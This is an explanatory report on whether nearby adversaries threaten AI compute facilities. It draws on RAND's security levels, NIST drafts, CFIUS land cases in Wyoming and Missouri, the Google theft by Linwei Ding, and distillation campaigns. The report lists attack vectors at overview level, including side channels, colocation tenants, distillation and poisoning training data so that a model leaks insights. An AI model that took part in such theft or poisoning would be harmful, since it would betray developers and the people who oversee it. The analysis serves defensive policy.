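# Whether physical proximity still matters for espionage against high-value compute facilities

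## What is guarded at a compute facility, and what counts as near

A compute facility is a data center whose chips train or run valuable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal from these facilities and, in a crisis or war, to disable them. They can attempt much of this over the internet, yet governments increasingly ask who owns the land around sensitive sites. Whether that concern is justified depends on what an adversary gains by being close, which depends first on what there is to steal.

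### What a spy or a saboteur would want

According to *Data Center Security* (2026), a guide for developers by the law firm WilmerHale, data centers in general attract foreign adversaries because they hold sensitive data in one place, house advanced chips that US export controls keep from rivals, and depend on control systems that an attacker can manipulate. Data centers used for AI also contain other things that adversaries want.

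The best-known guarded asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concentrates on them because they condense the computing, data and research that went into the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million in computing, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense but still needs chips to run the model and a description of its architecture, which the weights may reveal. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

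Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how for building a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up study, notes that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one working model, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

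The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, whereas an important insight may fit into an overheard phone call. Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden channel out of a building carries a thousand bits per second. Sending one terabyte would take about 250 years, a page of notes about 16 seconds, and a 256-bit encryption key about a quarter of a second. Such a channel is too slow for someone listening outside to copy the weights directly, but it may be enough to steal an idea, or a key that helps them get the weights another way.

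User data is another target, since people and companies send their documents and questions to these models. A foreign service may also want to know how large a training run is, when it began, or whether the new chips work. Neither RAND study is about this kind of information, but a rival government would plausibly value it, and learning it probably takes less access than obtaining anything else on the list.

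In espionage, a spy copies information, leaves the original in place and tries to go unnoticed. Sabotage damages, delays or corrupts the work, and a saboteur does not need to carry anything out of the building. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warn that the failure of a single machine can set off a cascade that halts a training run of several weeks, and that attacks on power and cooling can shut down service. Operators limit the damage by saving the state of a run at intervals and restarting from there, so a short interruption does far less harm than a wrecked building.

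Sabotage can be done by force. According to WilmerHale, drones directly hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Some sabotage is quieter, and the victim may not discover it for a long time. For example, an attacker who tampers with training data wants the run to finish and produce a subtly flawed model. Both RAND studies deal only with theft, so their long lists of attacks don't include sabotage.

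### Five ranges

"Near" is too vague for judging a rule about land, so it helps to sort attacks by where the attacker, or the attacker's equipment, has to be.

| Range | Where the attacker works | Example | Can a land restriction touch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | Anywhere with a network connection | Stealing an employee's password; distillation, which means training a copycat model on the answers of the original | No |
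| Neighborhood | Beyond the fence, but close enough for a sensor, a radio or a camera | Aiming a directional microphone at a window | Yes |
| Tenant | In the same building, in rented space | Placing equipment in a room next to the target's servers | Only if the rule covers leases of space inside a building |
| Hands-on | At the equipment itself | Plugging a device into a server; walking out with a disk | No |
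| Supply chain | At a factory, a warehouse or a vendor, before the equipment or software arrives | Altering a network device in transit | No |

A land restriction here means any rule that limits who may buy, lease or hold land because of foreign ties. It is properly aimed at the neighborhood range, where it can increase the stand-off distance, the gap between the equipment and the nearest point that an outsider can occupy. The distance needed depends on the method of spying. One commercial directional microphone that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite has an effective range of 150 meters, so a few hundred meters of controlled ground would be enough to keep the equipment out of that device's range. Emissions from the equipment itself follow different rules, which researchers have measured in experiments.

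Hostile tenants are harder to classify. In many data centers, several companies rent space for their servers, an arrangement called colocation, and a hostile tenant of this kind is physically near. Guo and Tomlinson also write of "tenants", but they mean customers who share computing hardware. Such customers may be able to leak data from one another's work, or to draw power and generate heat in ways that do harm, and they may do so from another continent. They belong in the remote range because the classification depends on where the attacker sits.

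Insiders, meaning people with authorized access who steal, sabotage or help an outsider, can also act at different ranges. A technician with a badge works directly on the equipment, while an engineer with a login can do damage from home. A foreign intelligence service can recruit either of them at a conference far from the facility.

Where a spy needs to be also depends on what they want to steal. Model weights are stored on servers, which an operator can fence off. Researchers carry insights on their laptops and discuss them in conversation, so a spy may listen for those at an office, a home or a hotel room. Companies also now train single models across several sites. Microsoft, for example, links data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cable, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can target such connections and intercept the traffic. For a facility like this, "near" includes anywhere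 along the cable, which a buffer of land around the buildings would not cover.

### RAND's framework and its successors

The usual starting point for thinking about these attacks is still RAND's 2024 study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and searched the record for attacks that had worked in practice. They arrived at 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories:

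- running unauthorized code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, such as distillation
- nontrivial access to data or networks, including eavesdropping
- unauthorized physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, meaning bribery, extortion, planted job candidates and the like

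RAND did not sort the 38 attack methods by distance, but a rough sorting puts very few in the neighborhood range. The clear cases are eavesdropping and side-channel attacks, which exploit information that leaks through physical effects of computing, such as radio emissions or power use. Reaching an air-gapped network (one with no link to the outside world) may also require a nearby receiver. The number of methods is a poor guide to danger, however, because one that works is enough and a real operation usually chains several together. For example, an intruder who eventually gets physical access to the equipment may well have started by watching the guards from across the road.

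The study then ranks attackers by what they can spend on a single operation, in five classes of "operational capacity", and defines five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). A facility at SL3, for instance, can probably stop attackers of the third class. For each level, RAND lists the minimum measures a defender would need, including those of all lower levels.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Physical protection it adds |
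|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | What an ordinary cloud provider's data center offers |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Guards; entry only with authorization; a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Frequent sweeps for intruders and routine sweeps for unauthorized devices |
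| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Defenses against eavesdropping and the simplest emission attacks; no devices near the servers that hold the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Advanced side-channel defenses, such as added noise; supervised access for everyone |

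The last column is directly relevant to land. Guards appear at SL2, but protection against someone listening from outside appears only at SL4, where the attacker is a state. RAND generally put a measure at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack, based on experts' feasibility ratings. Under this scheme, spying on unintended emissions, which governments call TEMPEST, is a problem for facilities that must withstand foreign intelligence services. A facility that a criminal gang can break into over the network has more urgent problems. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the highest level, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

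The 2026 study carries the same categories and attacker classes over to algorithmic insights and arrives at 44 vectors. Six of them are new and specific to insights:

- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from devices hidden inside
- looking over someone's shoulder
- drawing secrets out of employees in conversation
- leaks through former employees
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later gives insights away

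Besides adding six entries to the end of the old list, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues dropped, split and added others. The most relevant change here is to the category for nontrivial access to data or networks, which grew from three vectors to nine. An attacker could use several of the new vectors from outside the fence, such as filming through a window, recovering speech from the vibration of objects in a room, or attacking a wireless device by radio. Their reason for the additions is that insights are smaller than weights. A camera pointed at a whiteboard was little use for stealing weights, except as one step in a much longer operation, but it may capture an entire insight.

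The defenses change accordingly, and for insights the fourth level includes radio shielding, soundproof rooms, noise on the windows and perimeter sensors. Among the experts RAND consulted, some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that the advanced physical measures were necessary or cost-effective, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential against a hostile state. Much of the wider argument about proximity is split between the same two groups. Outsiders cannot easily settle it, because those from the intelligence community may know of operations that they cannot describe.

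Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft, Special Publication 800-239, appeared in July 2026, after the federal AI Action Plan called for standards for high-security AI data centers. It divides the computing environment into four zones (computing, data storage, access and management) and describes the threats to them. Unlike the RAND studies, it covers sabotage as well as theft, including insiders who wreck systems, floods of requests that overwhelm a service, and tampered hardware. It contains almost nothing about the neighborhood range because it leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, and the vetting of staff to a related effort.

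The draft is not binding, but the law firm Wiley Rein writes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the final version may be incorporated into government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have been. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, existing standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions except for classified settings. These documents give operators little guidance on how much empty ground to keep around a commercial facility.

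### Who reviews the land

The main federal body is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Secretary of the Treasury. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) explains that CFIUS can review three kinds of deal for national security risks: those that could give a foreigner control of a US business, some smaller stakes in businesses with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and some real estate transactions. The real estate reviews cover property in or serving air and sea ports, and property close to military installations or other sensitive government sites. The U.S. Treasury expressly links these reviews to the risk that a foreign holder could collect intelligence on what happens there.

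The distance that counts as close depends on which list an installation is on. It is within one mile for some installations and up to 99 miles for others, according to *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States Has Expanded Its Real Estate Jurisdiction* (2025). The committee's rules apply to leases and certain other rights in land as well as to purchases.

A private compute facility does not get such a zone merely by being valuable. If a foreign company buys the field next door, the real estate branch applies only when the field is also in a port or near a listed government site. ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns, Government Oversight Is Redefining Data Center Development* lists several grounds for CFIUS to review an investment in a data center itself, including a location at the landing point of an undersea cable, work on export-controlled technology and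 the holding of Americans' sensitive personal data.

US states have their own land laws, and Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* describes state legislatures as actively adding restrictions on foreign purchases. It notes that state and federal lawmakers are most concerned with farmland and with property near military, intelligence, research and critical infrastructure sites. Officials and lawyers most readily cite a federal case, the forced sale of a cryptocurrency mine near a strategic military base in Wyoming. ArentFox Schiff's *CFIUS Expansion Bill Targets Foreign Adversary Purchases of US Agricultural Land* reports that the Moolenaar bill in Congress would widen CFIUS's reach over land deals that involve foreign adversaries.

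There are three main views on whether land rules of this kind help protect compute facilities. One is that an adversary with a foothold nearby can collect intelligence and carry out sabotage in ways it could not from abroad. Another is that remote hacking and insiders account for so much of the risk that land rules mostly serve as a signal. The third is that bans on foreign landholding are overbroad and discriminate against Chinese Americans. CKGSB Knowledge's *Cost of US Foreign Land Ownership Laws*, from a Chinese business school, adds that the bans may drive away talented Chinese nationals.

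## The case that nearby adversaries are a real danger

People who see nearby adversaries as a real danger include threat analysts at Microsoft, former intelligence officers and several members of Congress. They accept that hackers do a great deal of damage from abroad.

The case for also worrying about nearby adversaries rests on four claims, and the evidence for them varies in quality. An adversary based near the site can watch and listen for years, bring in equipment under the cover of an ordinary business, and reach the site's staff and the utility lines that serve it. It can also act quickly in a crisis because its people and equipment are already there.

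The main advantage of watching from next door is time. Someone in a parked car may have an hour before a guard comes over, whereas the staff of a neighboring business can look across the fence every day. They could learn when the guards change, which contractors visit and when trucks deliver new servers. L.J. Eads, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, says in the Daily Caller News Foundation's November 2025 article *US Nuclear Bomber Fleet Shares Fence With Trailer Park* that some methods of surveillance and electronic attack need a line of sight or a short distance. Eads expects China to use such access to map a base's communications before a war and disrupt them during one. At a compute facility, a patient observer might learn how fast a new building is filling with equipment without going inside.

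Commercial cover can also keep equipment near a guarded site without anyone asking about it. Bryan Dean Wright, a former CIA operations officer, told the same outlet that storage units and shipping containers near a base could hide attack drones. He also said a device that imitates a cell tower could collect data from the phones of people on the base, whom a foreign service could later try to recruit. The neighbor and the insider would then be part of the same operation. Wright's claim about utility lines is much bolder. He said spy tools can connect to the local grid and "fry systems" on the base, but the article gives no example of anyone doing this.

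The claim about speed comes mostly from David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank. His 2026 testimony to the House intelligence committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, begins with an imagined crisis over Taiwan in which Chinese drones launch from trucks, warehouses and farms just outside American bomber bases. He modeled this on Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian bombers with drones it had trucked into Russia.

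Nearly all of these examples involve military bases. The case that comes closest to a compute facility is in Wyoming.

### The crypto mine in Cheyenne

In June 2022, MineOne bought 12 acres in a Cheyenne business park from the local economic development organization. The company was registered in the British Virgin Islands and majority-owned by Chinese nationals. It planned to build a bitcoin mine, a site full of specialized computers that compete to earn new coins by processing bitcoin transactions. CoStar News' *Wyoming Data Center Site Up for Grabs After US Bans China-Controlled Firm* lists Microsoft and Walmart among the other companies in the park. A Microsoft data center that supported the Pentagon stood across the street, and F.E. Warren Air Force Base, which controls nuclear-armed Minuteman III missiles, was about a mile away.

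In August 2022, two months after the sale, a Microsoft team that assesses national security threats sent CFIUS a report on the mine. The team warned that the location could let the Chinese "pursue full-spectrum intelligence collection operations", according to a New York Times investigation that The Japan Times also carried. *Feds Cite National Security Concerns Over Wyo. Bitcoin Miners* (Wolfson, 2023), an article in the Wyoming outlet Cowboy State Daily, quotes more of the 16-page report. Microsoft wrote that it had "no direct indications of malicious activities by this entity". But it suggested, "pending further discovery", that the computing power of an industrial mine, combined with the presence of an unknown number of Chinese nationals so close to the data center and the missile base, created serious openings for an attack.

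The computing power is the weaker of those two reasons. Bitcoin machines use chips that do one calculation very fast and almost nothing else, so they would hardly help anyone break codes or sort intercepted messages. But a site full of them provides a large power supply and a good excuse for racks, cables and visiting technicians. Microsoft did not know how many people worked there, and the published passages give no reason to suspect them other than their nationality and their workplace.

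There was also an innocent explanation for the location. Li Jiaming, president of Bit Origin, a company involved in the mine, told the Times that the investors picked the site because the local utility, Black Hills Energy, had agreed to supply it with power. This is plausible, since bitcoin mines and data centers both need cheap land and a great deal of electricity. *CFIUS Authority and History* (Lower, 2024), a research memo for the Wyoming legislature, put the supply at up to 45 megawatts at first and 75 later. The whole city of Cheyenne uses about 100 to 120 megawatts, according to Sean Murphy of Bison Blockchain, an American firm that had worked with MineOne on the project. Mines and data centers compete for land and power, and Fortune (2024) reported that Nic Carter, a bitcoin investor, thought the interests of rival data centers were a likelier explanation for the alarm about the mine.

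Reporters and litigants learned a fair amount about the mine's owners, but not whom they answered to. Bison Blockchain sued after its partners pushed it out, and court papers from the case tied the mine to Bitmain, a Chinese company that claims about 90 percent of the world market for bitcoin machines. According to Wolfson, the Times found no direct link between the mine's owners and the Chinese government or Communist Party, but it did find that a Bitmain subsidiary gave a party guesthouse as its address. An employee said that Chinese local governments lend out such addresses so that companies can set up quickly, according to Caldera's (2024) summary of the Times article, *Across U.S., Chinese Bitcoin Mines Draw National Security Scrutiny*. Yet fewer than 150 of the millions of companies registered in China use a party guesthouse address. Another firm bought a separate plot near the Microsoft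 data center and sold a different lot to the group behind the mine. Its head is a party member who once sat on a government advisory panel in Wuhan.

Neither MineOne nor the seller had told CFIUS about the purchase. MineOne filed only after the committee's staff had looked into the deal because of a tip from the public, which the Times traced to Microsoft. Meanwhile, the company went ahead with construction and finished in 2023. That October, a government official told the Times that measures were in place to limit any intelligence gathering from the site.

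On May 13, 2024, 21 months after Microsoft's warning, President Biden ordered MineOne to sell the land within 120 days and to remove its equipment and everything it had built, including anything underground, within 90 days. Until it had done so, its staff could enter the site only to carry out the order. Federal officials could inspect the premises, examine hardware and information systems, and interview employees, and CFIUS could object to the buyer. Presidential orders arising from CFIUS cases are rare (Lower counted eight earlier ones), partly because companies usually abandon a deal once they know that the committee will refer it to the president.

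### The base, the equipment and the data center

Biden's order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads* (Federal Register, 2024), relies on credible evidence that the buyers "might take action that threatens to impair the national security of the United States". It does not find that anyone at the mine had spied. The order gives two reasons for concern: foreigners owned land so close to a strategic missile base, and the site held specialized equipment, some of it from abroad, that was "potentially capable of facilitating surveillance and espionage activities". The government has not published an explanation of how the equipment might do that. The law firm Willkie (2024) considered the imported equipment one of the most salient features of the case.

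The Treasury Department's *Statement on the President's Decision Prohibiting the Acquisition by MineOne* (2024) gives the same two reasons and explains why CFIUS did not settle for safeguards. The committee may negotiate them with a buyer only if it can verify and monitor them, and here it concluded that it could not. A lack of trust probably played a part, since Paul Rosen, the Treasury official responsible for investment security, used the announcement to remind companies that CFIUS expects "complete, accurate, and timely information".

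Neither document mentions Microsoft's data center. The Department of Defense's *DOD Statement on the President's Decision* also limits its concerns to the base, apart from a general remark that the department now considers risks to civilian infrastructure on which defense depends. So Microsoft raised the alarm, but the publicly stated reasons concern only the base and the equipment. The data center may have mattered more in private, because US intelligence agencies prepare an unpublished threat analysis for each CFIUS case.

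The law gave officials good reason to concentrate on the base. CFIUS could review the purchase because the land lay within a mile of a listed military installation, and the data center alone would not have brought it under the committee's real estate powers. The government also left many similar mines alone. The Times had found mines with Chinese owners or operators in at least 12 states (Rowe, 2024, *President Biden just shut down a Chinese crypto miner in Wyoming*). This suggests that Chinese ownership and machines were not enough to prompt an order, and that closeness to the missiles made the difference.

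Supporters saw the order as common sense. For *Biden Orders Chinese-Owned Cryptocurrency Mine Near F. E. Warren To Shut Down*, Jean (2024) spoke to Tucker Fagan, a retired colonel who once commanded the base. Fagan mentioned the mine alongside the Chinese spy balloon that had crossed the country and argued that Americans should keep track of who buys property where. Wyoming's governor also welcomed the decision, and had already signed a law that lets counties and the state's homeland security office investigate land sales near critical infrastructure.

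Four days before the order, an American competitor, CleanSpark of Las Vegas, had agreed to buy the site and a second MineOne site in the city for $18.75 million. CleanSpark said it had not known an order was coming. Jean reported in *Former Chinese Crypto Mine Near Cheyenne Air Force Base* (2024) that CFIUS had to approve the sale. The two sites eventually sold for $22.5 million. By December 2024 MineOne's buildings and machines were gone. Bison Blockchain, which had sued for $22 million, received $4.1 million.

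If the Chinese equipment was the danger, that danger may have returned. Murphy complained in Wolfson's *Wyoming Bitcoin Company Gets $4.1 Million In Chinese Crypto Mine Settlement* (2024) that CleanSpark had bought Chinese mining computers for the project: "Everything that was sent packing is now all coming back." Murphy had a grievance against CleanSpark, believing that its money had helped the other side in the lawsuit. But the complaint is plausible, since Feith told the House committee that almost all American crypto mines run on Chinese-made equipment. Baxtel's *CleanSpark* page, part of a data center directory, lists a facility in the same postal code as fully operational.

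An American owner can search its machines and refuse entry to strangers, and it answers to US courts. But if a manufacturer in China could misuse the machines remotely, the sale did not remove that risk. Fear of the people on the site therefore explains the forced sale better than fear of the hardware does.

### Feith and the wider perimeter

In his testimony, Feith discussed the Wyoming case as part of a larger argument that counterintelligence should follow sensitive technology into private companies. During the Cold War, he told the committee, the most sensitive American technology was mostly inside government laboratories, military bases and a fairly small defense industry. Much of it now belongs to private companies. He argued that the security perimeter of the most sensitive sites has to extend well beyond the fence, because nearby farms, warehouses and commercial properties can matter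 as much as gates and guards.

Feith pointed to drones that appeared over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on about 17 nights in December 2023, and to other drones over Barksdale, a bomber base in Louisiana, in March 2026. Nobody has publicly established who flew them or from where, so the incidents show a gap in the bases' defenses but provide little evidence about the danger from neighboring land. Feith credited the Treasury with extending CFIUS's jurisdiction around bases in 2024 but called progress since then slow. He asked the government to keep checking whether its land rules cover new methods of attack.

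Feith was more specific about AI, but he mostly did not tie its risks to nearby property. His concern about data centers was the equipment inside them. A foreign power with remote access to enough batteries and power controls could switch huge loads on and off and destabilize the grid without owning land nearby. For the companies that build leading AI models, he listed three threats to organize around: hacking, insiders and distillation. He connected data centers to nearby property only in his recommendations, where he asked for land, drone-defense and grid powers that reflect both the possibility of launching drones from nearby commercial property and the vulnerability of large data centers. His testimony therefore supports a wider perimeter around bases. It supports one around data centers mainly if one fears an attack from close by, and it does little to show that a neighbor could steal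 a model.

### Two cases at Whiteman

Both of Feith's on-the-ground examples come from Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, home of the B-2 stealth bomber. A court established the main facts of one, but the central claim in the other remains an allegation.

On December 2, 2025, Air Force patrolmen answered a report of a suspicious minivan near the edge of their base. The driver, Qilin Wu, a Chinese national, said he had come to see the B-2. The patrolmen told him he could not photograph or film the installation. He returned the next day, and investigators found 18 images and videos on his phone, including some of the fence, a gate and military equipment. Wu also admitted to photographing another Air Force base. He pleaded guilty to one count of photographing a vital military installation without authorization, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Unlawfully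 Photographing Air Force Base*. The maximum sentence was a year, and in August 2026 the Air Force announced that he had received six months.

The court did not convict Wu of espionage, and the prosecutors' announcement does not mention a foreign government or anyone who received the pictures. The Aviationist's *Chinese National Sentenced to Six Months After Unlawfully Photographing Whiteman AFB* (2026) explained that people may generally photograph American bases from public land, and that plane spotters often do. Investigators treated Wu differently because he returned after a warning and photographed more than the aircraft. The case shows that a person can record the perimeter of a nuclear bomber base from outside it, and that guards may notice. It has little to do with owning land, since Wu arrived in a minivan with Massachusetts plates.

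The other case is a trailer park of about 25 acres that shares a fence with the base and lies less than a mile from its runway. The Daily Caller News Foundation, using information from State Armor, a group that campaigns against Chinese Communist Party influence, traced the park through several companies to a couple living in Canada, whose company bought it in 2017. The couple belong to a movement founded by Miles Guo, a Chinese tycoon who was convicted of fraud by a US jury in 2024 and has spoken of past work for Chinese intelligence. One of the couple had also sat on the board of an investment firm whose partners included Chinese state companies.

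Those are links between people, and they do not all suggest a tie to Beijing. Guo's movement says it aims to bring down the Chinese Communist Party, and the outlet acknowledged that Guo's real relationship with Beijing is unclear. Nothing in its report shows anyone at the park collecting intelligence. The former officials it interviewed described what a hostile owner could do there.

The allegation nevertheless spread quickly. Within days, the Office of Representative Alford (2025) wrote to the Treasury that party affiliates "potentially" owned the park. In December, Senator Eric Schmitt asked for a CFIUS review. His office's *Senator Schmitt Calls for Review of Chinese-Owned Land Near Whiteman AFB* (2025) referred to the owners' "alleged ties" in its summary but to "ties" in the text of his letter. He wrote that CFIUS appeared never to have examined the purchase. The sale took place a year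 before Congress gave CFIUS its power over land near bases, which may limit what a review could achieve now.

Missouri then moved to cancel the registration of the partnership that ran the park, because it had failed to correct its details for a registered agent, the person who receives legal papers on a company's behalf. Feith cited this action and accurately described it as a matter of corporate registration. Denny Hoskins, Missouri's Secretary of State, called such a lapse near a base suspicious, but he wrote in The Missouri Times that his office does not "make national security determinations". Even Eads, who thinks the park is dangerous, warned against confusing compliance with counterintelligence in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Authorities Put CCP-Tied Trailer Park Next To Top Secret US Bomber Base*.

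The Whiteman cases establish less than their prominence in the testimony suggests. They do support the narrower point that an owner with hidden backers could hold land along the fence of a nuclear bomber base for eight years before a news outlet, not the government, publicly raised the question.

### The tenant in the next rack

Sara Shah and Tal Feldman argue in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (2026) that when American and Chinese companies rent space in the same building, they create a threat similar to the one posed by the Wyoming mine, and that this threat has gone almost unnoticed. Shah is a former national security official at the Commerce Department, and Feldman is a law student who has worked as an AI engineer for the federal government.

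Shah and Feldman write that more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers are colocation sites, where tenants share power, cooling and network connections. An American company could in principle be training a model inches from the servers of a Chinese company that is subject to Beijing's intelligence laws. The landlord relies on locked doors, cameras and access logs to keep customers out of each other's racks. But technicians, many of them local contractors on short jobs, constantly replace servers. Shah and Feldman argue that a tenant or technician who is there regularly could get around those safeguards and leave a spying device near the target or swap a component for one that sends data elsewhere.

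Those who see nearby adversaries as a real danger consider the problem worst abroad, where American regulators have little authority. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are spending billions of dollars on data centers in Southeast Asia, and American firms want space in the same markets. Almost nothing is vacant, so tenants take whatever space is available, and landlords seldom tell them who else is in the building.

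The argument about tenants shows what an adversary gains from being close better than the argument about neighboring land does. A tenant is already past the fence and the front door and has an everyday reason to carry electronics inside. A tenant is also close enough that distance hardly weakens a radio signal or blurs a picture.

The argument also has limits. By Shah and Feldman's own figures, colocation accounts for only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. They do not estimate how much frontier AI work shares a building with outsiders, and a developer with its own campus has no other tenants to worry about. Some of the risks they describe, such as flaws in the software that divides a machine among customers, do not require an attacker to be in the building. A contractor with a badge who swaps a part is an insider, regardless of who rents the next rack.

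Shah and Feldman want regulators to set minimum standards for access, staff screening and hardware checks at sites doing sensitive AI work, and they want AI companies to find out who their neighbors are. They also suggest that CFIUS could block foreign ownership of data centers, and that the Commerce Department could ban equipment made by adversaries. These remedies have little to do with who owns the surrounding land. The US government has recently moved the other way. A January 2025 rule would have required companies to keep model weights on separate servers from other companies' data, but Shah and Feldman describe it as effectively dead. In early 2026 the Trump administration shelved a draft measure against Chinese equipment in American data centers to avoid antagonizing Beijing.

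### The missing case

Nobody who holds this position has cited a public case in which a neighbor, or a tenant in the same building, stole something from a compute facility. Microsoft had seen no sign of malice, and Biden's order was about what the owners might do. Shah and Feldman describe a method but name no victim.

The usual reply is that such spying would rarely come to light. Someone who only listens or watches leaves nothing behind for the victim to find, whereas a hacker may leave traces in the network. Governments that catch a nearby spy may also prefer not to reveal how they did it. Eads told the Daily Caller News Foundation that foreign services find electronic collection easier to maintain and hide from a distance, even 30 to 50 miles away. If he is right about that range, adversaries could collect from well beyond the one mile that CFIUS relied on in Cheyenne.

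A victim would not notice passive listening, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it does not happen, and the reply is a good one. The reply is less convincing for the other methods. A fake cell tower has to transmit, and a planted device or a container of drones is a physical object that someone can find. In Cheyenne, federal officials had the right to go through the hardware and question the staff. The later articles by Jean and Wolfson, which follow the site to its sale and clearance, report no discovery of spying equipment. Officials could have found some and kept it secret, but nobody outside the government can count that possibility as evidence.

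Secrecy also doesn't explain why other kinds of theft become public. Insiders hide their thefts too, yet Feith cites a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material. Either neighbors steal much less than insiders do, or they are much harder to catch, and we can't tell which from the known cases.

Supporters can fairly say that a government should not wait for a theft before acting near nuclear missiles, and the law does not require it to wait. But a test based only on what an owner might do is easy to meet. Many Chinese-owned businesses with electronic equipment and a view of a base would meet it, including those whose owners chose the site for its cheap electricity.

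## The case that hackers and insiders matter far more

This position starts from publicly known thefts. American companies and prosecutors have named employees who copied AI secrets and hackers who stole source code, but nobody has publicly named a facility's neighbor who did either. One Google employee carried out the best-documented theft of AI secrets using a work laptop.

### The theft at Google

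Google hired Linwei (Leon) Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software that helped the chips in Google's AI data centers run efficiently, so he could see designs that the company hid from most of its staff. According to the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 21, 2022, and May 2, 2023. He first copied their contents into a notes application and converted them to PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

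The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Ding stole more than 2,000 pages. The pages described the AI chips that Google designs for itself, the systems it builds around other companies' chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case did not include model weights. Ding took knowledge of how a leading compute facility works, and nothing in the charges suggests that he had to go near one to get it.

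His dealings with Chinese companies did not require a presence near Google either. Around June 2022, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed him an offer to become its chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to March 2023 and joined meetings there to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

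Google had guards, cameras and badge readers, required staff to escort their guests, and compared where each employee badged in with where they logged in. Ding got around the badge readers with a colleague's help. According to the indictment, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*, the colleague scanned Ding's badge on three days in December 2023 while Ding was in China.

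That same month, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of his work, and he signed a statement saying he had destroyed his copies. Google discovered the earlier uploads at the end of December, after it learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. By then 19 months had passed since the first upload. The FBI carried out a search on January 6, 2024, the day before Ding was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

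In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors cited his application for a government talent program in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. Judge Vince Chhabria found the evidence on this point insufficient and threw out all seven espionage convictions in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, and Miller (2026) reported a sentence of one day less than a year in prison.

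Ding's lawyers had told the jury that he never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). He is appealing, but the State Department sanctioned his business network in October (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions list included five Chinese entities (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

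The Ding case is strong evidence that an insider can take valuable AI secrets from a well-guarded company, but much weaker evidence about how foreign intelligence services work. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that Ding's known ties were to Chinese companies, which are distinct from the Chinese government. Google's loss is the same whoever was behind the theft, and a government can benefit from a theft it never ordered. But using the case to show that Beijing prefers insiders to neighbors depends on a link to the Chinese government that the court did not accept.

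### Copying a model through its public service

Distillation, or training a copycat model on the original's answers, requires even less access than Ding had, because the copier only has to open accounts with the developer's public service and send a very large number of questions. If it works well, the copier gets a model with some of the same abilities for much less than it cost to develop them. The copier does not get the original weights or learn how the developer built the model.

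In April 2026, the White House said foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns of this kind against American models. Feith repeated the accusation to the House intelligence committee and said the entities were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, which hide who is asking. He recommended stricter identity checks, limits on how fast an account can ask questions, and better ways to spot accounts that work together. The White House also committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web.

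The number of accounts indicates how hard the copiers were trying, but not how good their copies were. They also still need their own chips and engineers. Even so, distillation is a serious problem for anyone who wants to protect AI models mainly by controlling their physical surroundings, because developers sell their models' answers to strangers, who can use them to train copies without entering a building.

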